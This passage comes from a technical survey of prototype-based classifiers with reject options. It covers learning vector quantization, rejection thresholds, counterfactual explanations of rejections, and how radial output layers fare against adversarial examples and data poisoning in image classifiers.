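The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small number that usually shrinks during training. If each input is a single measurement, with a class A prototype at −1, a class B prototype at +1, and $\alpha = 0.1$, a class B example at 0.8 pulls the B prototype from 1 to 0.98. A class A example at 0.4 is on the wrong side of the border, so it pushes the B prototype from 1 to 1.06. This moves the border, which lies halfway between the prototypes, from 0 to 0.03, towards the misclassified example.

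With attraction alone, each prototype would settle near the mean of the examples assigned to it, as in k-means. Repulsion improves the border between classes, but it can push a prototype out of its own class's data. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Rees and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a trade-off between generative prototypes, which lie inside the cloud of their class, and discriminative ones, which may lie outside it and give a better border. This matters for distance rejection because an input's distance to a discriminative prototype is a poor measure of its distance from the class's examples.

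### A cost function for LVQ

LVQ1 is a heuristic that does not minimise any stated cost, and it can be unstable. Atsushi Sato and Keiji Yamada repaired this in 1996 with generalized LVQ. Let $d^+$ be the squared distance from a training example to the nearest prototype of its own class, and $d^-$ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Generalized LVQ minimises

$$E = \sum_i \Phi\big(\mu(x_i)\big), \qquad \mu(x) = \frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

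where $\Phi$ is an increasing function such as the logistic curve. The ratio $\mu$ lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the example gets the right label, so $E$ roughly tracks the number of errors. Gradient descent then moves two prototypes at every step:

$$w^+ \leftarrow w^+ + \alpha\,\Phi'\,\frac{4d^-}{(d^++d^-)^2}\,(x-w^+), \qquad w^- \leftarrow w^- - \alpha\,\Phi'\,\frac{4d^+}{(d^++d^-)^2}\,(x-w^-)$$

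In LVQ1 the step grows with the distance to the example, so one stray example can move a prototype a long way. Here the denominator keeps the steps small. With $\Phi(\mu)=\mu$ and an example 6 units from both prototypes, each step is $\alpha$ times 1/6. This correction is small but usable, whereas a Gaussian output trained by squared error gets almost no correction at that distance.

Generalized LVQ still depends on plain Euclidean distance, which irrelevant measurements can swamp. Matrix LVQ therefore learns the distance along with the prototypes:

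$$d_\Lambda(x,w) = (x-w)^\top \Lambda\,(x-w), \qquad \Lambda = \Omega^\top\Omega$$

This equals $\|\Omega(x-w)\|^2$, the squared distance after a learned linear transformation $\Omega$. Another version, local matrix LVQ, gives each prototype its own matrix, so class borders can curve.

Learning the metric can cause a linear form of feature collapse, because training can give zero weight to any measurement that does not help predict the labels. Saralajew and colleagues mention that a penalty on the eigenvalues of the matrix, developed for matrix LVQ, can reduce this over-simplification.

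Robust soft LVQ, which Sambu Seo and Klaus Obermayer published in 2003, centres a Gaussian on each prototype and trains the prototypes to maximise the probability of the correct labels. With one prototype per class, equal widths and equal priors, that probability is a softmax over negative squared distances, so adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves it unchanged.

### Chow's rule and five measures of certainty

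C. K. Chow's ambiguity rule, which was used to tell fresh catalytic converters from worn ones, is optimal when the class probabilities are known. If a wrong label has a loss of 1, giving $x$ its most probable label has an expected loss of $1 - \max_k P(k \mid x)$, and the rule rejects $x$ exactly when this exceeds the loss for rejecting, $C_r$. Chow showed in 1970 that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate. The class probabilities are not known for real data, so researchers mostly use the rule as a benchmark on artificial data.

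*Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2014) compared substitutes that take less computation and need only the prototypes. Each assigns an input $x$ a certainty $r(x)$, and the classifier rejects $x$ when $r(x) < \theta$. The true label of a new input is unknown, so $d^+$ now means the squared distance to the nearest prototype, and $d^-$ means the squared distance to the nearest prototype with a different label from that one.

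Relative similarity is the cost of generalized LVQ with its sign reversed:

$$r(x) = \frac{d^- - d^+}{d^- + d^+}$$

The distance to the decision border is $|d^+ - d^-| \,/\, 2\|w^+ - w^-\|$. A third measure is $-d^+$, the negated distance to the nearest prototype. Fischer and colleagues also tried using two thresholds to reject an input that is too near the border or too far from every prototype. With robust soft LVQ, the highest class probability can also be used as a measure.

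The prototypes at −1 and +1, with $\sigma = 1$ for the class probability, show how differently these measures behave:

| Input $x$ | Squared distance to nearest prototype | Distance to border | Class probability | Relative similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 81 | 10 | nearly 1 | 0.20 |

Border distance and class probability perform only ambiguity rejection, and both are highest at $x = 10$, where there may be no data at all. The distance to the nearest prototype performs only distance rejection. Relative similarity is low both at the border and far away, so it performs both kinds. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, also note that it approaches zero far from the data. (They print the squared length $\|w^+-w^-\|^2$ in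 the border formula. That only rescales the measure when there are two prototypes, but with more it understates the distance between widely separated classes.)

### What relative similarity can and cannot tell apart

For $x \geq 0$ in this example, relative similarity simplifies to $2x/(1+x^2)$, which has the same value at $x$ and at $1/x$. An input at 0.1, almost on the border, and an input at 10, nine units beyond the prototype, both score 0.20. A user therefore cannot tell from the score alone why the classifier rejected an input.

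It also uses a single threshold for both kinds of rejection. To reject every input more than two units beyond the prototype at +1, the threshold must be 0.6, which also rejects everything between −1/3 and 1/3. If the known classes overlap heavily there, the classifier rejects many inputs that belong to them. With a lower threshold of 0.1, it accepts inputs as far out as 19.9.

Still, any threshold above zero limits the accepted region, which a softmax threshold does not do. An accepted input must satisfy

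$$\frac{d^+}{d^-} \le \frac{1-\theta}{1+\theta}$$

With two prototypes, the points that satisfy this condition form a ball that contains the winning prototype but is not centred on it. With more prototypes, the accepted region for each is the intersection of such balls. The same is true of matrix LVQ, provided the matrix gives some weight to every direction. Researchers in open-set recognition later used distance ratios for similar reasons.

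The size of the balls depends on how far apart the prototypes are. Relative similarity needs no length scale $\sigma$, but it also doesn't account for how widely each class spreads. If the prototypes were at −10 and +10, an input at 20 would score 0.8, even if every training example of the +10 class lay within one unit of its prototype.

### The first comparisons

Fischer and colleagues tested the measures on five small datasets with three LVQ methods and one prototype per class. They raised the threshold step by step and plotted accuracy on the remaining inputs against the share of inputs that remained. A useful measure produces a curve that climbs quickly, because the first inputs it rejects are mostly misclassified. Each curve is an average over 100 runs.

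The combination of border distance and prototype distance did best almost everywhere, but finding its two thresholds took an exhaustive search. Relative similarity and border distance came close to it with less effort, except with some of the models on two datasets. On two overlapping artificial clusters, where Fischer and colleagues could compute Chow's rule exactly, these two simpler measures nearly matched it. *Efficient rejection strategies for prototype-based classification* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2015), a follow-up, found results comparable to those of an established reject option for support vector machines, and better in some cases.

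The distance to the nearest prototype did poorly on every dataset, but the experiment, like the LeNet-5 test, only counted errors on inputs from known classes. Such errors tend to occur near the borders between classes, and Fischer and colleagues suggest that the data held fewer outliers than ambiguous points. The curves therefore show that distance to the nearest prototype is a poor way to find a classifier's ordinary mistakes, but they don't show how well it catches unknown classes.

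### One threshold or one per prototype

Chow's rule needs only one threshold because a probability of 0.7 means the same risk of error everywhere. The risk at a given relative similarity can vary between regions of the input space, so *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2015) compared one global threshold with a separate threshold for each prototype. The threshold $\theta_j$ applies to all inputs whose nearest prototype is $w_j$, which make up that prototype's Voronoi cell.

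They built an artificial dataset, the pearl necklace, to show the problem. Five clusters lie in a row in the plane. The second has its centre at 44 and a standard deviation of 20, while the third has its centre at 85 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If each prototype sits at its cluster's centre, about 15% of the second cluster falls past the border at 64.5, nearer the third prototype, and gets the wrong label. A threshold of 0.9 in the third cell rejects most of these points and practically none of the third cluster, whose points all lie close to their prototype. The same threshold in the second cell would reject about nine tenths of the second cluster.

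### Finding the best thresholds

The search for a single cell's threshold is easy. It sorts the labelled examples by certainty and raises the threshold from the bottom. Moving the threshold past a misclassified example rejects an error without rejecting a correctly classified example, so the only thresholds worth considering are those where the next example up is correctly classified.

With several cells, the question is how to spend a fixed number of wrongly rejected correct answers. Fischer and colleagues give an example with three cells, here called A, B and C, and list how many errors each threshold catches:

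| Correct answers rejected in the cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in A | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Errors caught in B | 2 | 3 | 6 | – |
| Errors caught in C | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Giving up one correct answer in each cell catches 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 errors. Giving up three in C and none elsewhere catches 3 + 2 + 20 = 25. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible as prototypes are added, so Fischer and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves the problem one cell at a time. Let $e_j(i)$ be the number of errors caught in cell $j$ when it gives up $i$ correct answers, and let $F_j(n)$ be the most errors that the first $j$ cells can catch when they give up $n$ in total. Then

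$$F_j(n) = \max_{i}\,\big[F_{j-1}(n-i) + e_j(i)\big]$$

For A and B together, the best totals for 0, 1, 2 and 3 correct answers are 5, 6, 9 and 11. With C added and a limit of three correct answers, the best total is the largest of 11 + 1, 9 + 2, 6 + 10 and 5 + 20, which is again 25. The method always finds the optimum for the given data, but its running time grows with the square of the number of examples.

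Their faster, greedy alternative repeatedly raises the threshold in the cell where rejecting one more correct answer catches the most extra errors. That step alone would undervalue C, where rejecting the first correct answer catches only one extra error but the next two catch eight and ten. So the algorithm also checks whether taking all the rejected correct answers from one cell would catch more errors, and it looks further ahead when cells tie. It can still miss the optimum. If six correct answers can be rejected in this example, it catches 30 errors, while rejecting three from A and three from C would catch 31.

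A user who knows the best result for every budget can also apply Chow's costs afterwards. If a refusal has three quarters the cost of an error, rejecting a correct answer is worthwhile only if doing so also rejects more than three errors. In the example, rejecting three correct answers in C and none elsewhere then gives the lowest total cost.

### Where local thresholds win

On real data the greedy curves were almost identical to the optimal ones. Dynamic programming did slightly better on two datasets, mainly when the classifier rejected a large share of its inputs. Fischer and colleagues then used the greedy method to compare local with global thresholds on inputs held out from training.

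| Dataset | Contents | Where local thresholds helped |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters | Two overlapping artificial clusters | Nowhere |
| Pearl necklace | Five artificial clusters of unequal width | Robust soft LVQ and matrix LVQ |
| Image Segmentation | 2310 patches of outdoor scenes in 7 classes | Robust soft LVQ and matrix LVQ |
| Tecator | 215 meat spectra, high or low in fat | Matrix LVQ, slightly |
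| COIL-20 | 1440 views of 20 rotated objects | Robust soft LVQ |
| Adrenal tumours | Steroid markers of 147 patients, benign or malignant | Matrix LVQ, above 10% rejection |

On another dataset, which covers the survival of 306 patients after breast cancer surgery, all the LVQ curves matched those of a support vector machine up to 25% rejection.

Local thresholds help most when the model is too simple for the data. Robust soft LVQ uses one width for all prototypes and matrix LVQ uses one metric, so neither can fit a narrow cluster beside a wide one, and local thresholds compensate. Local matrix LVQ learns a separate metric for each prototype, and on the pearl necklace data set it reached the optimum with either global or local thresholds.

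Rejecting inputs improved accuracy by different amounts on different datasets. On Tecator, rejecting 10% of the inputs raised the accuracy of matrix LVQ on the rest from about 92% to 94%. For every 100 inputs, the 10 rejected included between two and three of the eight errors. On Image Segmentation, the same rejection rate raised the accuracy of local matrix LVQ from 95% to 98%, removing about three of the five errors per 100 inputs. On COIL-20, it reached 100% after rejecting fewer than 2% of the images.

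Local matrices cause a problem for distance rejection that tests on known classes could not reveal. Suppose the prototype at −1 weights squared distance by 4 and the prototype at +1 weights it by 1. Far from both, $d^-$ is about four times $d^+$, so relative similarity settles near 0.6 rather than falling towards zero. Every remote input on either side gets the +1 label, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts it. Unequal widths cause the same problem in a normalised radial basis function network.

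Setting a separate threshold for each class also requires enough errors in that class. Two errors among 50 labelled examples are very little evidence for where to set the threshold, so the method becomes less reliable as the number of classes grows.

Accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. If 0.8% of pregnancies in a dataset show an abnormality, a classifier that always predicts "normal" is 99.2% accurate. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) replaces accuracy in these plots with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases found. The paper applies these measures to relative similarity and class probability with a single global threshold.

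### Explaining a rejection

A doctor whose diagnostic program refuses a patient's blood test will want to know what was wrong with it. Artelt and colleagues answer with a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the input that would have led the classifier to accept it:

$$\min_{x'} \|x - x'\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(x') \ge \theta$$

The sum of absolute changes, $\|x-x'\|_1$, favours explanations that alter only a few measurements. The problem is easy to solve for relative similarity because the accepted region around each prototype is an intersection of balls (or ellipsoids, with a learned metric). The program finds the nearest acceptable point for each prototype and keeps the closest of these points.

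Such an explanation shows whether a rejected input lies near the class border or far from the known data, which the score does not. With prototypes at −1 and +1 and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier gives inputs at 0.1 and 10 the same score and rejects both. The counterfactual for 0.1 is 0.27, slightly farther from the border, while the counterfactual for 10 is 3.73, much closer to the known data.

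Artelt and colleagues tested the method on wine samples and three medical datasets. For breast cancer samples with 30 measurements, explanations for relative similarity changed about 13 measurements on average, while the simplest alternative, using the nearest accepted training example, changed all 30. They then added noise to a random 30% of the measurements and examined the inputs that the classifier rejected only because of the noise. The explanations included 96% to 100% of the disturbed measurements for relative similarity, but only 45% to 72% for border distance. This is probably because border distance depends only on position along the line joining two prototypes, so an explanation can move the input along that line and leave much of the noise in place.

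The alternative explanations changed nearly every measurement, so they easily included all the disturbed ones. It is not yet known whether any of these explanations help people, and Artelt and colleagues call for a user study.

### LVQ as the last layer of a deep network

All these experiments used short lists of measurements or features computed beforehand. Saralajew and colleagues proposed using LVQ as the output head of a deep network and training the prototypes and feature extractor together. They compute all distances with one matrix multiplication by expanding the squared distance, which avoids storing a copy of the feature vector for each class.

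A ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network) with a robust soft LVQ head reached 67.4% validation accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Saralajew and colleagues believed that nobody had trained a prototype classifier end to end on so many classes before. The head also cut the number of parameters by 25%. These results show that training with 200 classes is possible, but they do not include a comparison with an ordinary softmax head under the same conditions.

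They also tried two ways of rejecting inputs but did not report results. One was to draw a ball around each prototype and treat everything outside the balls as an outlier. The other was to add penalties for errors and refusals to the training loss. The balls pose a particular problem for this head because its softmax loss depends only on differences between squared distances. An example can have almost no loss while its features lie far from every prototype, so nothing in the loss makes the balls small. Saralajew and colleagues suggest an extra term to push the features around each prototype towards a Gaussian shape.

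*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a similar design but does not call it LVQ. Each class has several prototypes, and the classifier uses only the smallest distance for each class, as LVQ does. A separate loss keeps a class's prototypes from collapsing into one. The model is a variational autoencoder, so it is also trained to reconstruct its input from the features. This encourages the extractor to keep information that the labels do not require, which may help prevent feature collapse.

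## Adversarial examples and the return of radial outputs, 2014 to 2021

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Such inputs gave researchers a new reason to study radial output layers, about ten years after these had fallen out of use in deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the linearity of ordinary networks for adversarial examples and claimed that RBF networks are "naturally immune" to them.

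### Why linear units are easy to fool

A linear unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with weights of average size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$ the output changes by about 20, although no single pixel has changed much. Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear around each input for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step:

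$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $J$ is the training loss, so the step moves every pixel in the direction that makes the correct label less likely.

A Gaussian unit responds only near its centre, so its confidence should fall as the image moves away. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on an RBF network with no hidden layers. It misclassified 55.4% of digits altered with $\epsilon = 0.25$, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A deep network they had trained on adversarial examples had a much lower error rate, 17.9%, but its average confidence on its mistakes was 81.4%. Calling the RBF network "immune" therefore means only that it has low confidence when it is fooled.

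They also fed classifiers 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5. A deep network with a softmax output failed on 98.35% of them and a linear softmax classifier on 59.8%, while the RBF network never failed. The test was easy for the RBF network because each noise pixel had a variance of 1, which puts the noise at an average squared distance of at least 784 from any fixed centre.

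The altered digits are much closer. Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a squared distance of 49, while shifting a 20-pixel stroke sideways by one pixel gives 40, so an RBF unit on raw pixels can hardly distinguish an attack from a harmless shift. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that such units generalise poorly because they are not invariant to any significant transformation. They also tried deep RBF networks, but every model whose response fell off steeply enough to resist the attack had high training error.

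### The deep-RBF network and its loss

Habib Zadeh and colleagues set out in 2018 to make deep RBF networks trainable. In their version, each class has a unit that measures

$$d_k(x) = \|A_k^\top f(x) + b_k\|_p^p$$

The matrix $A_k$ and the vector $b_k$ are learned, and the exponent $p$ is 1 for a sum of absolute values or 2 for a sum of squares. With $p = 2$ and $b_k = -A_k^\top \mu_k$, $d_k$ is the squared distance from the prototype $\mu_k$ under a learned metric, much as in matrix LVQ. LeNet-5's output is the special case where $A_k$ is the identity matrix. The network picks the class with the smallest $d_k$ and rejects the input if that $d_k$ exceeds a threshold $T$.

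Rejection depends heavily on the number of columns in $A_k$. If there are ten features and $A_k$ has two columns, $d_k$ depends on only two combinations of the features, so the features can change by any amount in the remaining eight directions without affecting $d_k$. With one column, the accepted region is an infinite slab. Habib Zadeh and colleagues' claim that rejection makes each class's region finite holds only when $A_k$ has full rank.

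Their training loss comes from metric learning, the study of how to learn distances that are small between similar objects and large between dissimilar ones:

$$J_{\text{ML}} = \sum_i \Big( d_{y_i}(x_i) + \sum_{j \neq y_i} \max\big(0,\ \lambda - d_j(x_i)\big) \Big)$$

The first term pulls the features of example $i$ towards its correct class $y_i$. The second pushes every wrong class away until its distance reaches the margin $\lambda$, which also prevents collapse. If all ten distances were the same number $D$ for every image, the loss per image would be $D + 9\max(0, \lambda - D)$, which is never below $\lambda$, while well-separated classes bring the loss close to zero. $\lambda$ mostly sets the units of distance, and accuracy barely changed over a wide range of values.

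Like LeNet-5's squared error, $d_k$ contains no exponential, so the gradient does not vanish for distant examples. When $p = 1$, the gradient is the same size at any distance. Habib Zadeh and colleagues also replaced LeNet-5's hyperbolic tangent units, which could saturate, with ReLU units.

The derivative of the metric-learning loss with respect to the distance from the correct class point is still 1 close to that point, where the derivative of LeNet-5's competitive loss is almost zero. Training therefore keeps tightening the clusters, which helps a distance threshold reject unfamiliar inputs.

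A soft version replaces the hinge with the smooth function $\log(1 + e^{\lambda - d_j})$. It equals the negative logarithm of the following output for the correct class:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{-d_k}}{\prod_{j \neq k}\left(1 + e^{\lambda - d_j}\right)}, \qquad p_{\text{reject}} = \frac{1}{\prod_j \left(1 + e^{\lambda - d_j}\right)}$$

These outputs do not sum to one. Class $k$ scores higher than rejection when $e^{-d_k}(1 + e^{\lambda - d_k}) > 1$. For a large $\lambda$, this means $d_k$ is below about $\lambda/2$. A user can adjust this threshold after training by changing $\lambda$ in these formulas.

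### Accuracy on MNIST

Habib Zadeh and colleagues used a feature extractor with two convolutional layers and ten output features. With a softmax head, the network reached 99.06% accuracy on the MNIST test set. The table gives its accuracy with radial heads when it rejects no inputs.

| Distance | Metric-learning loss | Soft version | LeNet-5's competitive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1$, identity matrix | 98.39% | 98.35% | 98.61% |
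| $p=1$, two columns | 99.22% | 99.23% | 98.93% |
| $p=2$, identity matrix | 98.46% | 98.35% | 97.18% |
| $p=2$, two columns | 98.99% | 99.00% | 93.64% |

The best radial head beats softmax by 17 images in 10,000, a difference too small to establish an improvement without repeated runs. With the identity matrix, where each class really has a single point, every version does worse than softmax by 45 to 188 images. Only the radial heads with unbounded accepted regions match softmax.

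In a two-dimensional toy problem with three classes, a softmax threshold accepted large empty regions. A radial head on the same hidden layer rejected most of that space, as well as the borders between classes. On MNIST, Habib Zadeh and colleagues tested rejection only with adversarial attacks. They proposed training on non-digits by adding the hinge term for all ten classes, but did not test this.

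### What the attacks found

They chose thresholds that lowered accuracy on clean digits to 98% or 95%, which means rejecting roughly 1% or 4% of the digits the network would have labelled correctly. They then attacked the first 100 test images with Foolbox, a library of standard attacks, at its default settings. Each attack tried to make the network label an image as each of the nine wrong digits, and an attempt failed if the network rejected the altered image.

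| Network | Targets reached out of 9, single-step attack | Targets reached out of 9, iterated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Deep-RBF, 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 |
| Deep-RBF, 95% | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Deep-RBF trained with noise, 98% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Deep-RBF trained with noise, 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Habib Zadeh and colleagues conclude that deep-RBF networks are much more resistant, especially to these two attacks. Their results for the iterated attack contradict this unless the network was trained on images with added Gaussian noise. Without that noise, and at the looser threshold, the attack reached almost four times as many targets as on the softmax network, although it had to change the images more (a root mean square change of 0.175 per pixel, against 0.050).

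The softmax row is also odd, because the iterated attack reached only one target in nine even though this network has no defence. L-BFGS, a slower attack built on a general-purpose optimiser, could often find adversarial examples, and on the softmax network it changed each pixel by only 0.049 on average. The iterated attack evidently missed some adversarial examples, so a low count in the table is poor evidence that a network is robust.

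The L-BFGS results are more informative and suggest a real but moderate gain in robustness. The attack had to change pixels by 0.072 for the deep-RBF network and by 0.116 for the version trained with noise, about 50% more than for the matching softmax networks. Some of the altered images had started to look like the target digit, so they might have fooled a person too.

The same attack also started from 200 images of grey noise and altered them until the network accepted them as digits. The deep-RBF network trained without noise required an average change of 0.040 per pixel, compared with 0.019 for softmax. Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network had rejected all the random noise it was given, but it measured distance in raw pixels. With a learned feature extractor, an attacker can deliberately cause feature collapse by searching for noise that the extractor maps close to a class.

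Habib Zadeh and colleagues also point to the tiny confidence of successful attacks, which was up to $10^{116}$ times lower than on clean digits at the looser threshold without noise. This probably follows from the formula alone. The accuracy tests used $\lambda = 550$, which puts the threshold near 275, so any input that is only just accepted will have a confidence on the order of $e^{-275}$, or about $10^{-119}$.

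### The objection from flat gradients

Most attacks follow the gradient of the network's output or loss. A Gaussian is nearly flat far from its centre, so an attack that starts there has almost no gradient to follow and may fail even if an adversarial example lies close by. This is called gradient masking, where a network's gradients don't help an attack find adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported that seven defences from ICLR 2018 relied on it. Gradient masking is an obvious concern with radial outputs because the flatness that made them hard to train also hinders gradient-based attacks.

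de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, shows both effects in one network. Every unit in it, hidden ones included, is a Gaussian of the largest scaled difference between any input and its centre:

$$h(x) = \exp\left(-\max_i \big(u_i (x_i - w_i)\big)^2\right)$$

Only one input at a time affects a unit's output, so an attacker cannot add up many small changes within the unit. But ordinary gradient descent reached only about 86% accuracy on MNIST. De Alfaro reached about 97% by replacing the slope of $e^{-z}$ with $-1/\sqrt{1+z}$ during training. At $z = 9$, the true slope has size 0.0001, while the substitute has size 0.32.

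When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, this network kept about 93% accuracy under both an iterated sign attack and projected gradient descent, which starts from random nearby points and then follows the gradient. An ordinary ReLU network fell to 0.06% under the sign attack but only to 67.4% under projected gradient descent. Both attacks search the same set of altered images, so projected gradient descent was missing most of the adversarial examples even on a network with no defence. De Alfaro grants that gradients near valid inputs are a poor guide to where this network's adversarial examples lie. An attacker could instead use the substitute gradients that made training possible.

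One way to check for masking is to attack a network with adversarial examples made on another network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) explains that masking leaves the boundaries between classes roughly where they were, so these examples should still fool a masked network. Habib Zadeh and colleagues ran this test, and only 0.55% of the L-BFGS examples made on the softmax network fooled the deep-RBF network at the looser threshold. However, only 2.22% fooled a second softmax network, so these examples rarely transferred to either network. Single-step examples transferred better, fooling the deep-RBF network 23.8% of the time and the second softmax network 39.4% of the time.

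Another check for gradient masking is to use attacks that need no gradients, which *REGroup* (2020) calls standard practice. *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that its radial network cannot be masking gradients because the gradients form patterns that people can recognise. This evidence is indirect, since a recognisable gradient may still be a poor guide to the nearest input that the network misclassifies. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) still described the usual remedy as the slow work of designing a stronger attack for each suspect network, and looked for a measure to replace it.

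### Attacks aimed at the rejection rule

An attack that merely lowers the score of the correct class will often push an image into the rejection region, where it does no harm. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, therefore designed one that avoids the region. Within a limit $\epsilon$ on the total change, it minimises

$$s_y(x') - \max_{j \notin \{0,\,y\}} s_j(x')$$

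Here $s_y$ is the score of the true class and class 0 stands for rejection. The attacker lowers $s_y$ while raising the score of a wrong known class, and so searches for a wrong label rather than a rejection.

The defence proposed by Sotgiu and colleagues adds detectors with Gaussian kernels to several layers of a finished network and rejects an input when no class gets a high enough combined score. They set it to reject 10% of clean images. Small changes to the images made the detectors reject more of them, because the altered images moved away from all the classes. Larger changes moved the images so close to a wrong class that the detectors could no longer tell them apart from its real members. Sotgiu and colleagues regard this kind of failure as a sign that the test is sound. An attacker allowed unlimited changes could replace the image with a picture of something else, so if accuracy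 never reaches zero, the attack itself has probably failed.

In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) used the same attack on detectors that were small RBF networks. When they attacked the older detectors of Sotgiu and colleagues, the search often got stuck inside the rejection regions because the gradient there was close to zero, which is direct evidence for the objection. The gradient of a kernel $e^{-\gamma r^2}$ has size $2\gamma r e^{-\gamma r^2}$, which at a distance of 5 is about $10^{-10}$ for $\gamma = 1$ and 0.08 for $\gamma = 0.1$. Crecchi and colleagues therefore computed the gradient on a copy of the detector with a smaller $\gamma$ and used it to attack the original.

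The RBF detectors resisted these attacks about as well as the detectors they replaced, with far fewer stored points. On MNIST, the detector with 10 trained prototypes reached 98.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with 98.4% for the one with 736 stored examples. Both kinds got worse as the changes to the inputs grew, but more slowly than the undefended network.

These detectors were added to networks already trained with softmax, so the results do not show how a deep-RBF network trained from the start would perform. An attack on such a network would be simple to write. The attacker could ignore the probabilities and minimise $d_j$ for a wrong class until it fell below $T$. The gradient would not vanish, for the same reason that training works. Habib Zadeh and colleagues do not report such an attack.

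### A model car and larger networks

In *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021) used the soft metric-learning loss to train a network that steered a radio-controlled car from camera images. The network was DAVE-II, from NVIDIA, which normally outputs a continuous steering angle. A radial output layer needs classes, so they divided the range from −30° to 30° into ten. The car stopped whenever the rejection output reached 0.6.

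To confuse the car, Burruss and colleagues laid black lines across the track and drove it past them twelve times with each network. With the softmax network, the car left its lane eight times and got through four times. With the radial network, it left its lane twice, got through three times and stopped safely seven times. On 1028 images with such lines, the radial network detected 90.8% of them with 96.4% precision, while a separate network that detects anomalies by trying to reconstruct each image detected 90% with 88.5% precision. The radial network took 44 milliseconds per image, compared with 118 milliseconds for the ordinary steering network and separate detector together, partly because several layers had been removed to make the radial head trainable.

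Twelve drives is a small sample, but stopping a car in front of strange markings is a reasonable use of distance rejection. The drives provide little evidence of how the method would handle an intelligent attacker, because nobody had designed the markings to get past the rejection rule.

In a second experiment, Burruss and colleagues poisoned the training data by adding a yellow note to pictures of traffic signs and relabelling them as 80 km/h signs. With 35% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on a softmax network and almost never on a radial one. Both networks failed when more than 70% was poisoned. Flat gradients cannot explain the difference, because this attack does not rely on gradients at test time, but the attacker again did not adapt the attack to the radial head.

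Amirian and Schwenker (2022), in *Radial Basis Function Networks for Convolutional Neural Networks*, attached radial layers to three standard image networks. They replaced the Gaussian with $h = 1 - r^2/\sigma^2$, where $r$ is the distance to a centre, so that gradients would flow, and fed the results through a linear layer and a softmax. Their best accuracy was 97.7% on CIFAR-10 but only 82.2% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 61.8% on 200 species of birds. The best published results they list for these datasets are 99.3%, 93.6% and 90.4%, though these came from different and often stronger networks.

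This design gives up the local response that made radial units attractive for rejection. The function $h$ falls without limit as an input moves away from the centre, and a negative weight in the linear layer makes the score rise as $h$ falls. With a single centre at 0, $\sigma = 1$, and weights of +1 and −1 for two classes, an input at 10 gets scores of −99 and +99, which the softmax turns into near-certainty for the second class. Amirian and Schwenker wanted to use the distances to find similar images and explain decisions, and they tested neither rejection nor attacks. Their centres also don't represent classes. A clustering loss that ignores the labels pulls each image towards its nearest centre, and in their pictures of MNIST the digits of one class form a ring around a centre that other digits share.

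## Center loss and learned prototypes in deep networks, 2016 to 2018

Class points returned to mainstream deep learning as an addition to softmax training. Researchers kept the linear head, which trained easily, and added a loss term that pulled each example's features towards a point for its class. This was useful in face recognition, where the people a system has to recognise are usually missing from its training data.

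### Center loss

A face-recognition network might learn from photographs of several thousand people and then have to decide whether two photographs of strangers show the same person. The linear head has no output for a stranger, so the system drops the head after training and compares feature vectors. This works only if the feature vectors for one person lie closer together than those for different people, which softmax training does not guarantee. In *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a digit classifier with only two features so they could plot them. Straight lines could separate the digits, but the features of each digit were widely scattered.

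Their center loss penalises this scatter:

$$L_C = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|f(x_i)-c_{y_i}\|^2$$

The sum runs over a batch, the small group of $m$ training examples that the network processes in one step, and $c_{y_i}$ is the centre for the label of example $i$. Training minimises $L_S + \lambda L_C$, where $L_S$ is the usual softmax loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the centre loss $L_C$.

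Center loss does not work on its own, because the network can reduce it to zero by shrinking all features and centres to zero. LeNet-5's squared-error loss could collapse in the same way if its class codes were learned instead of fixed. Adding the softmax loss prevents this, because that loss stays high when the features are identical and the linear classifier cannot separate the classes.

Ideally each centre would be the mean of its class's features. The features change at every training step, though, and recomputing the means over the whole training set each time would be impractical. Wen and colleagues therefore update the centres from the current batch:

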